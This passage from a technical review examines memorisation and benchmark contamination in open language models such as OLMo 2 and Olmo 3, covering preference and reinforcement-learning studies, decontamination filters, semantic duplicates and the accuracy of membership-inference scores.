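The earliest detailed measurements come from Google's *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which used synthetic Python programs to compare ways of training on the same data. In RLHF (reinforcement learning with human feedback), a separate reward model learns from rated examples and then scores the main model's answers, so the main model never trains directly on the rated text. IPO, a relative of DPO, trains the main model on preferences without a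 reward model.

The researchers compared the model with a control model that had not trained on these programs. They counted an example as memorised if the model's completion came within 10 per cent of the true text by edit distance and the control model's did not. They also planted 100 invented file paths containing people's names, each in about 15 programs.

| Use of the examples | Model | Code memorised | File paths memorised or reproduced |
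|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Pappu and colleagues conclude that direct preference learning carries a higher risk of memorisation than RLHF. The code results support this, though they come from different models. The file-path results barely support it, since IPO left almost as little trace of the paths as RLHF did. The conclusion also may not hold for DPO, which has a different loss.

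They tested prompts separately. They gave the model 50 tokens of a prompt used in reinforcement learning and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. Even after 70 passes through the data, with only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, it had memorised less than 0.5 per cent of the prompts. The rate stayed below 1 per cent for the larger Gemini Pro.

In the test on ordinary code, only 43 to 47 per cent of 319 memorised examples remained memorised after reinforcement learning, although the paper's summary says that most examples memorised in fine-tuning remain so. With a strong penalty, the model still reproduced file paths in 54.8 per cent of cases, the same as before reinforcement learning, but with the weakest penalty it did so in only 12.6 per cent. In the KTH rerun of OLMo 2, by contrast, most of the average likelihood effect survived post-training, though likelihood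 is a far more sensitive measure than reproduction.

Little research examines DPO itself. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues from theory that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. It compares upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible reward, and DPO's limit includes an extra term for data outside the training pairs. But a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error is larger, so the claim needs experiments.

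OLMo 2 would suit such an experiment, because its released preference files contain both answers to each prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, describe a membership score for preference pairs called PREMIA:

score = p_model(y₊ | x) / p_ref(y₊ | x) − p_model(y₋ | x) / p_ref(y₋ | x)

An auditor could use OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint as the reference model and compare the preference pairs used in training with held-out pairs written by the same models and graded by GPT-4o. The auditor would need to separately analyse pairs whose prompts also appear in the SFT data.

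### Questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero

Barbero and colleagues followed their SFT experiment with one on reinforcement learning. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers had trained from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model using PPO on public questions. They gave the model the opening of its usual prompt, a plain-text instruction that ends just before the problem, and collected 100,000 outputs. The model consistently wrote a question, then its reasoning, then an answer.

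Some of the questions matched training questions word for word. One asked for the quotient of

(3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) / (2 + 3z)

and the model went on to give the correct answer. Chance can't plausibly explain a match with so many arbitrary numbers. But the paper gives no count of verbatim matches, so the rate remains unknown.

The model may also have learned some of Open-Reasoner-Zero's training questions before reinforcement learning. The pre-training data of its base model, Qwen 2.5, are undisclosed, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong signs that the data contain well-known maths problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 test questions from MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 21.2 per cent of the questions exactly, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed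 any exactly.

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether extracted questions could replace the originals in training. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 57,000 questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero data, used the resulting model to generate 100,000 examples, and removed faulty ones with Gemini 2.5. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of the remaining examples. It did about as well on four maths benchmarks as the model trained on the original questions.

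This result is weak evidence of memorisation, because Qwen models can improve on such benchmarks with very poor training signals. Wu and colleagues found that even random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of the maths version of Qwen 2.5, partly because the model adapted to the answer format. Training on unrelated maths problems might have worked as well as training on the extracted ones, but Barbero and colleagues didn't test that.

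### What a rise in likelihood can settle

To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training, Barbero and colleagues compared the probability of each training question under the base model and under Open-Reasoner-Zero. Many questions became more probable, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

How remarkable this is depends on a question's length. For a 50-token question, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ averages 0.60 per token, which would suggest that the base model had already learned the question or a close variant. For a 15-token question, the average is only 0.18. The rise to 10⁻⁵ brings these averages to 0.79 and 0.46 respectively.

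Prior knowledge in the base model can't by itself explain the increase, because both measurements include it, so something changed during reinforcement learning. But the study reports no held-out questions from the same source, so the increase may only reflect better prediction of maths questions in general. The largest increases among so many questions are also weak evidence about a typical question.

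Reinforcement learning may also make memorised data easier to retrieve. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models on 1,052 factual questions, none involving email addresses. Before and after training, they asked the models for the addresses of 200 people from the Enron email archive, leaving out addresses that anyone could guess from the name. With ten attempts per person, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 15.5 per cent of the addresses before training and 37 per cent after.

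The researchers report the checkpoints with the highest recall, which probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. Still, the models couldn't have learned the addresses from the new training data. In the run for which the researchers plot recall over time, the model never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so it wasn't merely guessing more often. A model may therefore have learned a text long before reinforcement learning, even if the text becomes extractable only afterward.

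The Olmo 3 branch that skips SFT and DPO allows a cleaner version of the Open-Reasoner-Zero test, because Ai2 removed questions that overlapped with the earlier training data. An auditor could compare the remaining questions with held-out ones from the same sources, before and after training. The filter may have missed paraphrases, but the auditor could search the earlier data for them, which isn't possible with Qwen 2.5.

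### Traces in the answers

The likelihood signal from reinforcement learning has been weak where researchers have used better controls. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used perplexity, a measure based on average log-likelihood, to distinguish Open-Reasoner-Zero's training questions from others with an AUC of 0.72. But the other questions came from different sources, mostly competitions. On four models whose training and non-training questions were puzzles of the same kind, the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.59.

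The models' answers reveal more about which questions were used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that after RLVR, a model's answers to the same question are more similar, especially in their algebraic steps, and that this effect is stronger for training questions. They sampled 32 answers per question, measured the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour, and averaged the ten smallest distances. Using this average to identify training questions gave an AUC of 0.75 for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 0.57 to 0.80 for the four puzzle models.

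Many of the repeated phrases restate the question, which suggests how models could memorise prompts after all. If a rewarded answer begins by repeating the question, the update trains the model to write the question's words. But the effect may be small, since models in *Unmasking the Secret Code* barely memorised codes that they could copy from the input.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with RLVR on a selection of MATH questions for up to 60 passes and used other MATH questions as controls. The change in the likelihood of a reference solution distinguished trained questions from controls with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. Comparing how often the models solved each question before and after training, and how their token probabilities had shifted, gave AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84. For questions the models always solved both before and after training, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55.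 This is consistent with the advantage formula, under which a question with only correct answers produces no reward-driven update.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, likewise report that RLVR can change a model's behaviour on training questions without a matching rise in likelihood-based signals. An auditor who measures only the likelihood of prompts or reference solutions could therefore miss that a model was trained on them.

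### False statements the model taught itself

A correct final answer can follow reasoning that contains false statements. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the update also makes the false statements more probable. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models memorise these statements.

They trained six models with GRPO on questions about a set of stories and articles (QuALITY) and on general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA). From rewarded answers, another language model picked out false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question with three other options. The researchers put these questions to eight checkpoints and the starting model, and calculated

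memorisation score = average recall after the statement − recall just before it

Recall here means choosing the false statement. If a model doesn't choose the statement at the last checkpoint before writing it, but does at three of the next six checkpoints, the score is 50 points. For comparison, the researchers extracted false statements from answers to questions the models never trained on.

| Memorisation score, in points | Rewarded, QuALITY | Not trained on, QuALITY | Rewarded, TriviaQA | Not trained on, TriviaQA |
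|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| Average of six models | 5.66 | 0.47 | 4.01 | −0.13 |

Over both datasets, recall rose by 4.83 points for rewarded statements and 0.17 points for the others. The log-probability of rewarded statements also jumped at the next checkpoint and stayed higher. A model could write something false, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correct itself and still earn the reward. Such corrections made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 4.01 for statements it had retracted and 4.15 for those it hadn't.

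The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the 0.17 comes from different questions. Some of the gap could come from training on a question, regardless of what the model wrote about it. False statements from unrewarded answers to the same questions would be a better control. But scores were generally higher for questions the model rarely answered correctly. This is expected if the reward is responsible, because the few correct answers to those questions have the largest advantages.

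Choosing a statement from four options is also different from producing it unprompted. The figures come from the researchers' own training runs, so they show what reinforcement learning can do to Olmo 3 rather than what Ai2's training did. OLMo 2's RLVR used mathematics and checkable instructions, which probably give the model fewer opportunities to make false statements about the world.

### Training text that no dataset lists

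If a model repeats a false statement that it learned in this way, a search of the released training data may find no match, because the model generated the words during training and the prompt set doesn't contain them. The auditor could then conclude that the model had just made the statement up, when it had trained on those words. A full audit of reinforcement learning would need the generated answers, with the reward and training step for each.

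Ai2 releases the answers used in DPO because they are part of the preference data. The OLMo 2 paper's summary of the release doesn't mention the answers the model wrote during RLVR, so an auditor would have to check whether the published logs contain any. Olmo 3's release covers every stage but may not include these answers either.

Running the released checkpoints on the same prompts would produce similar answers but not the originals. A 200-token answer with an average probability of 0.8 per token has about a 4 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of reappearing in a given attempt. New samples could still show which false statements a model tended to make at that point in training.

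Storing the originals need not take much space. In Atmakuru and Goyal's TriviaQA runs, one pass produced about 27,000 answers of at most 1,024 tokens each. That is at most 28 million tokens, compared with about 1.3 billion in OLMo 2's SFT data. A developer could also create a control group by sampling 16 answers to each question and training on eight chosen at random. The other eight would come from the same model and question, so any lasting difference in likelihood between the two groups would be due to the training.

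## How much benchmark material is in the open corpora, and does it raise scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, so an auditor knows exactly which text to search for. The auditor can then test whether a leak raised the model's score, using the questions that didn't leak as controls. The effect may be small, as it was for the questions that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted only four times.

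### MMLU questions in OLMo 2's training data

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. In *GAPERON*, a report on fully open French-English models from the research institute Inria, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched for the MMLU questions in infini-gram indexes of the OLMo corpora. They found the exact text of 24 per cent of the questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1 per cent in the first OLMo's. One source, in OLMo 2's DCLM web pages, was an educational website that had copied much of the electrical-engineering section, including answers and explanations.

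The 24 per cent is a rough estimate. The researchers searched for the question alone, so "Which of the following statements is true?" counts as leaked if any page contains that sentence. A copied question with different formatting doesn't match. Even when a match is correct, the page may not include the answer.

Godey and colleagues suspect that a quality filter caused the increase between the two versions. The DCLM project chose its web pages with a classifier trained to prefer synthetic instructions and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" over ordinary web text. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, into 99,965 web pages and used this classifier to rank all 100,000 texts. Every question from MMLU and GSM8K ranked in the top 5 per cent.

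A filter that keeps only the top 5 per cent would make such questions about 20 times as common, turning one leaked page in a million into one in 50,000. The test used few questions, and real leaked pages may look less tidy, but it shows how a filter meant to improve the data can concentrate benchmark questions in it.

### Why do other models also do better on these questions?

The researchers split MMLU into questions with a match in OLMo 2's data and questions without one, and tested ten models on both parts. These are the accuracy differences for six of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model did better on the matched questions.

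| Model | Science and technology | Humanities | Social sciences | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.9 | +14.2 | −1.1 | +3.1 | +8.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | +2.1 | +8.7 | −1.0 | +4.2 | +6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +5.8 | +11.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Gaperon Young 8B | +2.5 | +7.2 | +2.6 | +5.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | +5.1 | +5.8 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | +5.8 | +6.1 | −6.3 | +0.2 | +3.9 |

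OLMo 2's gap is in the middle, and Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on different data, has a larger one. If leaks in OLMo 2's own data caused the gap, OLMo 2 should have the largest.

The other models may have memorised the same pages, since anyone can collect them from the public web. The matched questions may also be easier. A question that appears on many websites is more likely to concern standard material, and a model could learn the answer from other pages on the subject. Godey and colleagues mention these possibilities but don't choose between them.

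The mix of subjects probably also contributes to the gap. For all ten models, the overall gap is larger than the average of the four subject gaps, which suggests that more of the matched questions come from subjects on which the models score higher.

The first OLMo isn't among the ten models tested, but it would be a useful control because its corpus contains only 1 per cent of the questions. If it also scored about six points higher on the questions that match OLMo 2's data, leakage could explain little of the gap. Even if leakage explained all of OLMo 2 7B's gap, it would have raised the model's total MMLU score by only about 1.5 points (0.24 × 6.2).

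HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the right continuation of a short text, provides slightly stronger evidence. Many of its texts come from the how-to website WikiHow. The researchers searched OLMo 2's data for the last sentence of each WikiHow prompt together with the correct continuation, so a match includes the answer. They found matches for 19 per cent of these prompts.

On these matched texts, OLMo 2 1B scored 76.7 per cent, 4.3 points above its average for all WikiHow texts. The seven other models gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points, or 1.6 on average. Subtracting this average leaves 2.7 points that can't be explained by the matched texts being easier in general. The effect on the whole HellaSwag score would be less than half a point, and the researchers give no margins of error. The other models may have trained on the same WikiHow articles, in which case the comparison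 would underestimate the effect.

### What happened when Ai2 removed the leaks

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon to remove benchmark questions from the training data. They concentrated on mid-training and the long-document stage, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

The program takes short strings from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark questions. When one matches, it extends the match in both directions, dropping a question after 11 strings that don't fit. It then calculates

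overlap = (total weight of the question's strings found in the document) / (total weight of all the question's strings)

Rare strings have a higher weight. If a question consists of strings with weights 5, 4, 1 and 1, and the document contains only the first two, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. A similar calculation for the answer normally contributes a quarter of the final score, and decon removes documents that score above a threshold. Its first version missed leaks from two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, because it processed their questions incorrectly.

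Much of the leaked material was in FLAN and in Nemotron, a set of synthetic questions and answers. Some of it was entire validation or test sets. FLAN's developers built it by inserting benchmark questions into templates, and it can include validation questions from DROP. Ai2 had used the same selection from FLAN for OLMo 2, so leaks may have inflated OLMo 2's DROP score too.

To measure the effect of leaked benchmark material, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training on 100 billion tokens twice, with and without decontamination. Removing the leaked material substantially lowered some scores, including those on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics test Minerva. A set of LeetCode programming problems was so hard that the model scored close to zero either way, and a multiple-choice version of SQuAD was so easy that the leak made no difference.

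The entire GSM8K test set had leaked into the corpus, yet the model scored higher on it after decontamination. Marin 32B's developers had reported a similar result and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test. Finding a whole test set in the corpus therefore doesn't establish that the score is inflated.

This is the most direct evidence that naturally occurring leaks raise an OLMo model's scores, because the two runs were otherwise matched. But it doesn't isolate memorisation, because the program removed each benchmark's training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP, as well as its test questions. The model trained on the cleaned data therefore also had fewer similar questions to learn from.

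For post-training data, Ai2 used an older filter that removed any example containing at least half of a test question's eight-token runs. To avoid false matches, it ignored generic phrases and, especially in mathematics, runs made up mostly of single symbols.

### Duplicates with different wording

Such filters compare wording, so they can miss rephrased questions. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates. They count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

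For each programming problem, the researchers took the most similar 0.1 per cent of texts in each of five Olmo 3 datasets and examined 100 of them, either the nearest or a random sample. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text duplicated the problem, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it flagged. Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one duplicate among its nearest texts, as did 75.9 per cent of the much harder CodeForces problems.

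The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates they had identified by hand. But false positives push the figures up. The first judge reported duplicates in 4.5 per cent of the MBPP pairs that the researchers had labelled unrelated. If its errors were independent, a problem with no duplicates among 100 texts would have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰) of at least one false match before the second check.

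The MBPP result is still believable. About 40 per cent of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than this error rate would produce, and exercises such as calculating the volume of a sphere are common in programming courses. For CodeForces, the judge made no errors on the unrelated pairs.

Some types of duplicate are more worrying than others. The researchers used a language model to sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type.

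| How the training example relates to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word the same | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another natural or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

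One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Kadane's algorithm, a well-known method, solves both, and few people would call it cheating for a student to learn it from a textbook. The 75.9 per cent is therefore better understood as the share of CodeForces problems for which a suitable method can be learned from the corpus than as the share that leaked.

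### Why text filters miss them

Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found. The best method removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces pairs, Ai2's method for Olmo 3 removed 5.8 per cent, and all the methods together removed 10.9 per cent. No single method removed more than 0.3 per cent of the MBPP pairs.

The MBPP figures understate how well the filters work. Ai2 had already filtered the mid-training and post-training data for its own benchmarks, including MBPP, so the only duplicates left there were those the filters had missed. CodeForces is a fairer test because it isn't among the benchmarks Ai2 lists for Olmo 3. Even with CodeForces, comparing wording can't be expected to find the many pairs that share only an algorithm.

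Some newer methods also compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that shortlists training examples by shared strings and by embeddings. A language model then classifies each one as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or similar only in style. In a check against 30 benchmarks, the filter removed 20,671 post-training examples, about 0.09 per cent of the total. These examples matched 6 per cent of the benchmark questions. That percentage can't be compared directly with the 75.9 per cent for CodeForces, because the benchmarks, data and definitions differ.

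*Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, matches eight-word sequences and uses an embedding search for the mathematics and knowledge tests most prone to leaks. People then check every training example that is very similar to a test question. Its developers acknowledge that such filters can't rule out all leakage.

### ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement-learning data

The search also found exact copies. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. At least 49.5 per cent of the test puzzles were in the reinforcement-learning data for the Olmo 3 branch that answers directly, and Ai2 reports ZebraLogic scores for that model. Among puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70 per cent. It is unclear why Ai2's filter, which should have caught exact copies, missed these.

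The 7B model's ZebraLogic score was 18 per cent after SFT, 28.4 per cent after DPO and 32.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably caused the last increase. That is plausible, but the larger increase came during DPO, where they found no duplicates. Reinforcement learning on other problems could also have improved the model's logic.

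An auditor could test this by comparing the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If the leak raised the score, accuracy should rise more on the copied puzzles than on uncopied ones with the same grid size.

According to Spiesberger and colleagues, Ai2 has since fixed the error. Correcting the dataset doesn't change models already trained on the earlier version, so an auditor needs to know which version each model used. The researchers also warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the copies only because Ai2 had published the data.

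### Training on duplicates deliberately

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen questions) and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. As controls, they used a related benchmark for each test and also fine-tuned on the non-duplicate corpus texts with the most similar embeddings.

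MuSR, the third benchmark, tests reasoning about long stories that a program builds from a tree of facts. The researchers used only its 250 murder mysteries and made duplicates by writing new stories around the same trees. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so any effect on MuSR scores should come from the fine-tuning. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
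|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories, same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
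| | New Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both seen and unseen questions. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with seen problems, while new solutions helped with both seen and unseen problems. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, but puzzles that also had reordered clues and changed categories lowered accuracy to about 28 per cent. The ZebraLogic and MBPP results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies or duplicates of many "unseen" questions.

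The comparison with similar texts is weak for MuSR, because the nearest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR problem. The experiment lacks a control set of new murder mysteries, generated by the same program from different trees. If training on these also raised the score by 20 points, the gain would come from practising this type of puzzle rather than from duplicated test questions.

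The model also scored higher when the worked solutions were better, which suggests that it gained from practice. After three passes through exact copies, it reached 87.1 per cent with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5 per cent with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. In the MBPP search, about 40 per cent of matches from the most similar 0.1 per cent of texts were duplicates, which gives about four duplicates of a given problem per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 questions was as follows.

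| Base model | Clean data | With exact copies | With semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The difference between clean data and semantic duplicates was statistically significant for all three models. But the amount of duplication is realistic only for a single question, since the duplicates together made up 5 per cent of the data. The duplication rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have far more natural duplicates than MuSR's long stories.

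For Olmo 3, the effect also appeared late. After five passes, the two runs scored about the same on unseen questions. Part of the later difference arose because the clean run's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent. Ai2 used only two passes for Olmo 3's own SFT. The p-values account for differences between questions, but not for chance differences between training runs.

### Is shallow generalisation different from memorisation?

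Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They avoid the word "memorisation" because the model also improves on questions it saw no duplicates of.

The unseen questions are controls for the seen ones, so a model that has memorised particular questions should score higher on the seen half. After training on exact copies, the difference was only 0.6 points for MuSR but 14.2 points for MBPP. In the more realistic experiment, Qwen3 8B correctly answered 99.2 per cent of the exactly copied questions and 65.6 per cent of the unseen ones. The same kind of contamination can therefore produce memorisation, generalisation or both.

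The word "shallow" is harder to defend. It depends on scores on the related benchmarks not rising, and two of the three benchmarks were poor tests. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories paired with MuSR, so the researchers could easily have missed an improvement. They paired ZebraLogic with a science test that contains no logic puzzles. MBPP had the most suitable partner, HumanEval, which is another set of Python problems. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent after training on semantic duplicates, so at least in this case, the model seems to have become better at programming.

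Asking for answers without written reasoning may help to separate recall from skill, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) applied this test to 700 training questions from MATH, which both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 had trained on. The post-trained OLMo 2 7B answered 14.3 per cent correctly, compared with a reference score of 10.0 per cent, and Olmo 3 7B answered 22.1 per cent, compared with 17.0. For OLMo 2, the test gave only 88 per cent confidence that the difference indicated contamination, although the questions were in the model's training data. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned gave at least 99.5 per cent confidence, so a score can miss contamination that the probabilities reveal.

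## How well can membership be judged without seeing the corpus?

If a model is closed, outsiders have to rely on membership inference to judge whether it trained on a certain novel or benchmark. Researchers can test membership inference methods on OLMo 2 by checking the results against its open corpus. For most kinds of text, the methods are only slightly better than guessing.

### Four common scores

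The simplest score is the loss, loss(x) = −log p(x) / n for a text x of n tokens. A low loss suggests that x is a member, but x may just be easy to predict. The other three scores are meant to correct for this.

The zlib ratio uses zlib, a standard compression program. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a text's compressed size as a stand-in for its complexity.

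zlib ratio = loss(x) / compressed size of x in bytes

Suppose a template page has a loss of 1.2 and compresses to 150 bytes, while a news report of the same length has a loss of 1.8 and compresses to 300 bytes. The template looks more like a member if we compare loss alone. Dividing loss by compressed size gives 0.008 for the template and 0.006 for the report, so the report looks more like a member by the zlib ratio. The ratio is only useful for comparing texts of similar length, because compressed size grows with length and average loss doesn't.

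Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely k per cent of a text's tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of one text the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and those of another text 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.02. Both texts have a loss of about 0.88. With k at 20, only the least likely token counts, so the first text scores −1.20 and the second −3.91, which makes the first look much more like a member.

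Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for the alternatives at its position:

zₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The score is the average of the lowest k per cent of the z values. A token with a probability of 0.3 gets a z of 1.53 if 70 other tokens have 0.01 each, and −1.53 if one other token has 0.7. Training raises the correct token's probability relative to the alternatives, so a high z suggests that the text was in the training data.

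### Benchmarks that misled

To test such scores, researchers need texts they know were or weren't in the training data. Many early benchmarks inferred this from dates. WikiMIA, from 2023, counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after a 2023 cutoff as non-members. Other benchmarks did the same with Stack Exchange posts and Chinese patents. Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on data split this way, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

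But old and new texts also differ in subject, vocabulary and style. A program that looked for mentions of 2023 could classify many of the articles without querying any model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that such "blind" classifiers beat the membership-inference methods on these benchmarks, so a high score on them is not evidence that a method detects training data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) introduced MIMIR, which takes members from the training portions of its corpora and non-members from the held-out portions of the same corpora. In controlled tests of this kind, both that paper and *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference attacks often barely beat guessing.

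MIMIR may be biased in the opposite direction. Its filter is loose, so the non-members in every domain measured share more than 30 per cent of their 13-token runs with the training data. The model has trained on much of their wording, which makes them harder to tell from members.

### Matching the two groups

Shi and colleagues designed OLMO-DETECT to avoid both problems. It covers nine kinds of data from OLMo 2's three training stages. Each kind has between 110 and 1,040 members and as many non-members, with about 217,000 tokens in each group.

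The non-members come from held-out files or from parts of the source collections that Ai2 didn't use. For DPO, the researchers ran unused prompts through Ai2's procedure for generating and grading answers. They then applied their 20 per cent limit on shared 13-token runs. The remaining texts have an average overlap of 5.3 per cent.

Next, they chose members that resemble the non-members in quality, date and wording. They compared wording with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if every token is equally frequent in both groups and 1 if the groups share no tokens. For dated texts, a program minimised

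JSD + (|μ_M − μ_N| + |σ_M − σ_N|) / σ_N

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dates of the members (M) and non-members (N). The program started from a random selection of members and tried ten million swaps of one text for another. It kept swaps that lowered the total, and occasionally one that raised it, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre selection.

As a check, the researchers trained a blind classifier on the words in each text (a "bag of words"). Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of data, so membership can't be judged from the words alone. The check isn't fully independent, because the program had already matched the groups by token frequency. It also doesn't test word order or layout, which could still differ between the groups.

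### Results on OLMo 2

Shi and colleagues tested 15 methods that need no labelled examples and three that do. These are the AUCs of the four scores described above, averaged over the post-trained 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B models.

| Score | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
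| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best of the 15. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it found 28 per cent of the members.

Labelled examples hardly helped. The best of the three methods that learn from them also reached 0.68 when trained on the kind of data being tested, but only 0.61 when trained on the other eight kinds. An auditor of a closed model seldom has confirmed members to train on.

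ReCaLL puts a known non-member in front of a text and measures how far the text's likelihood drops, assuming that it drops more for members. It failed on the maths problems of GSM8K, where its AUC was 0.10, meaning that it ranked members below non-members about 90% of the time. The added problem had served as an example of the format and made the members easier to predict. An auditor who did not already know which problems were members would have tended to label members as non-members and non-members as members.

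### Mathematics, repetition and model size

The peak at mid-training comes from the kind of data tested at that stage. The next table averages results across the eight methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Data | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K prompts with worked examples | Post-training (RLVR) | 0.90 |
| GSM8K problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| MATH prompts with worked examples | Post-training (RLVR) | 0.74 |
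| Java code | Pre-training | 0.64 |
| Web pages (DCLM) | Pre-training | 0.62 |
| WildChat conversations | Post-training (SFT) | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow and Math Stack Exchange | Mid-training | 0.61 each |
| Python code | Pre-training | 0.59 |
| Aya instructions | Post-training (SFT) | 0.59 |
| Web pages on mathematics | Pre-training | 0.57 |
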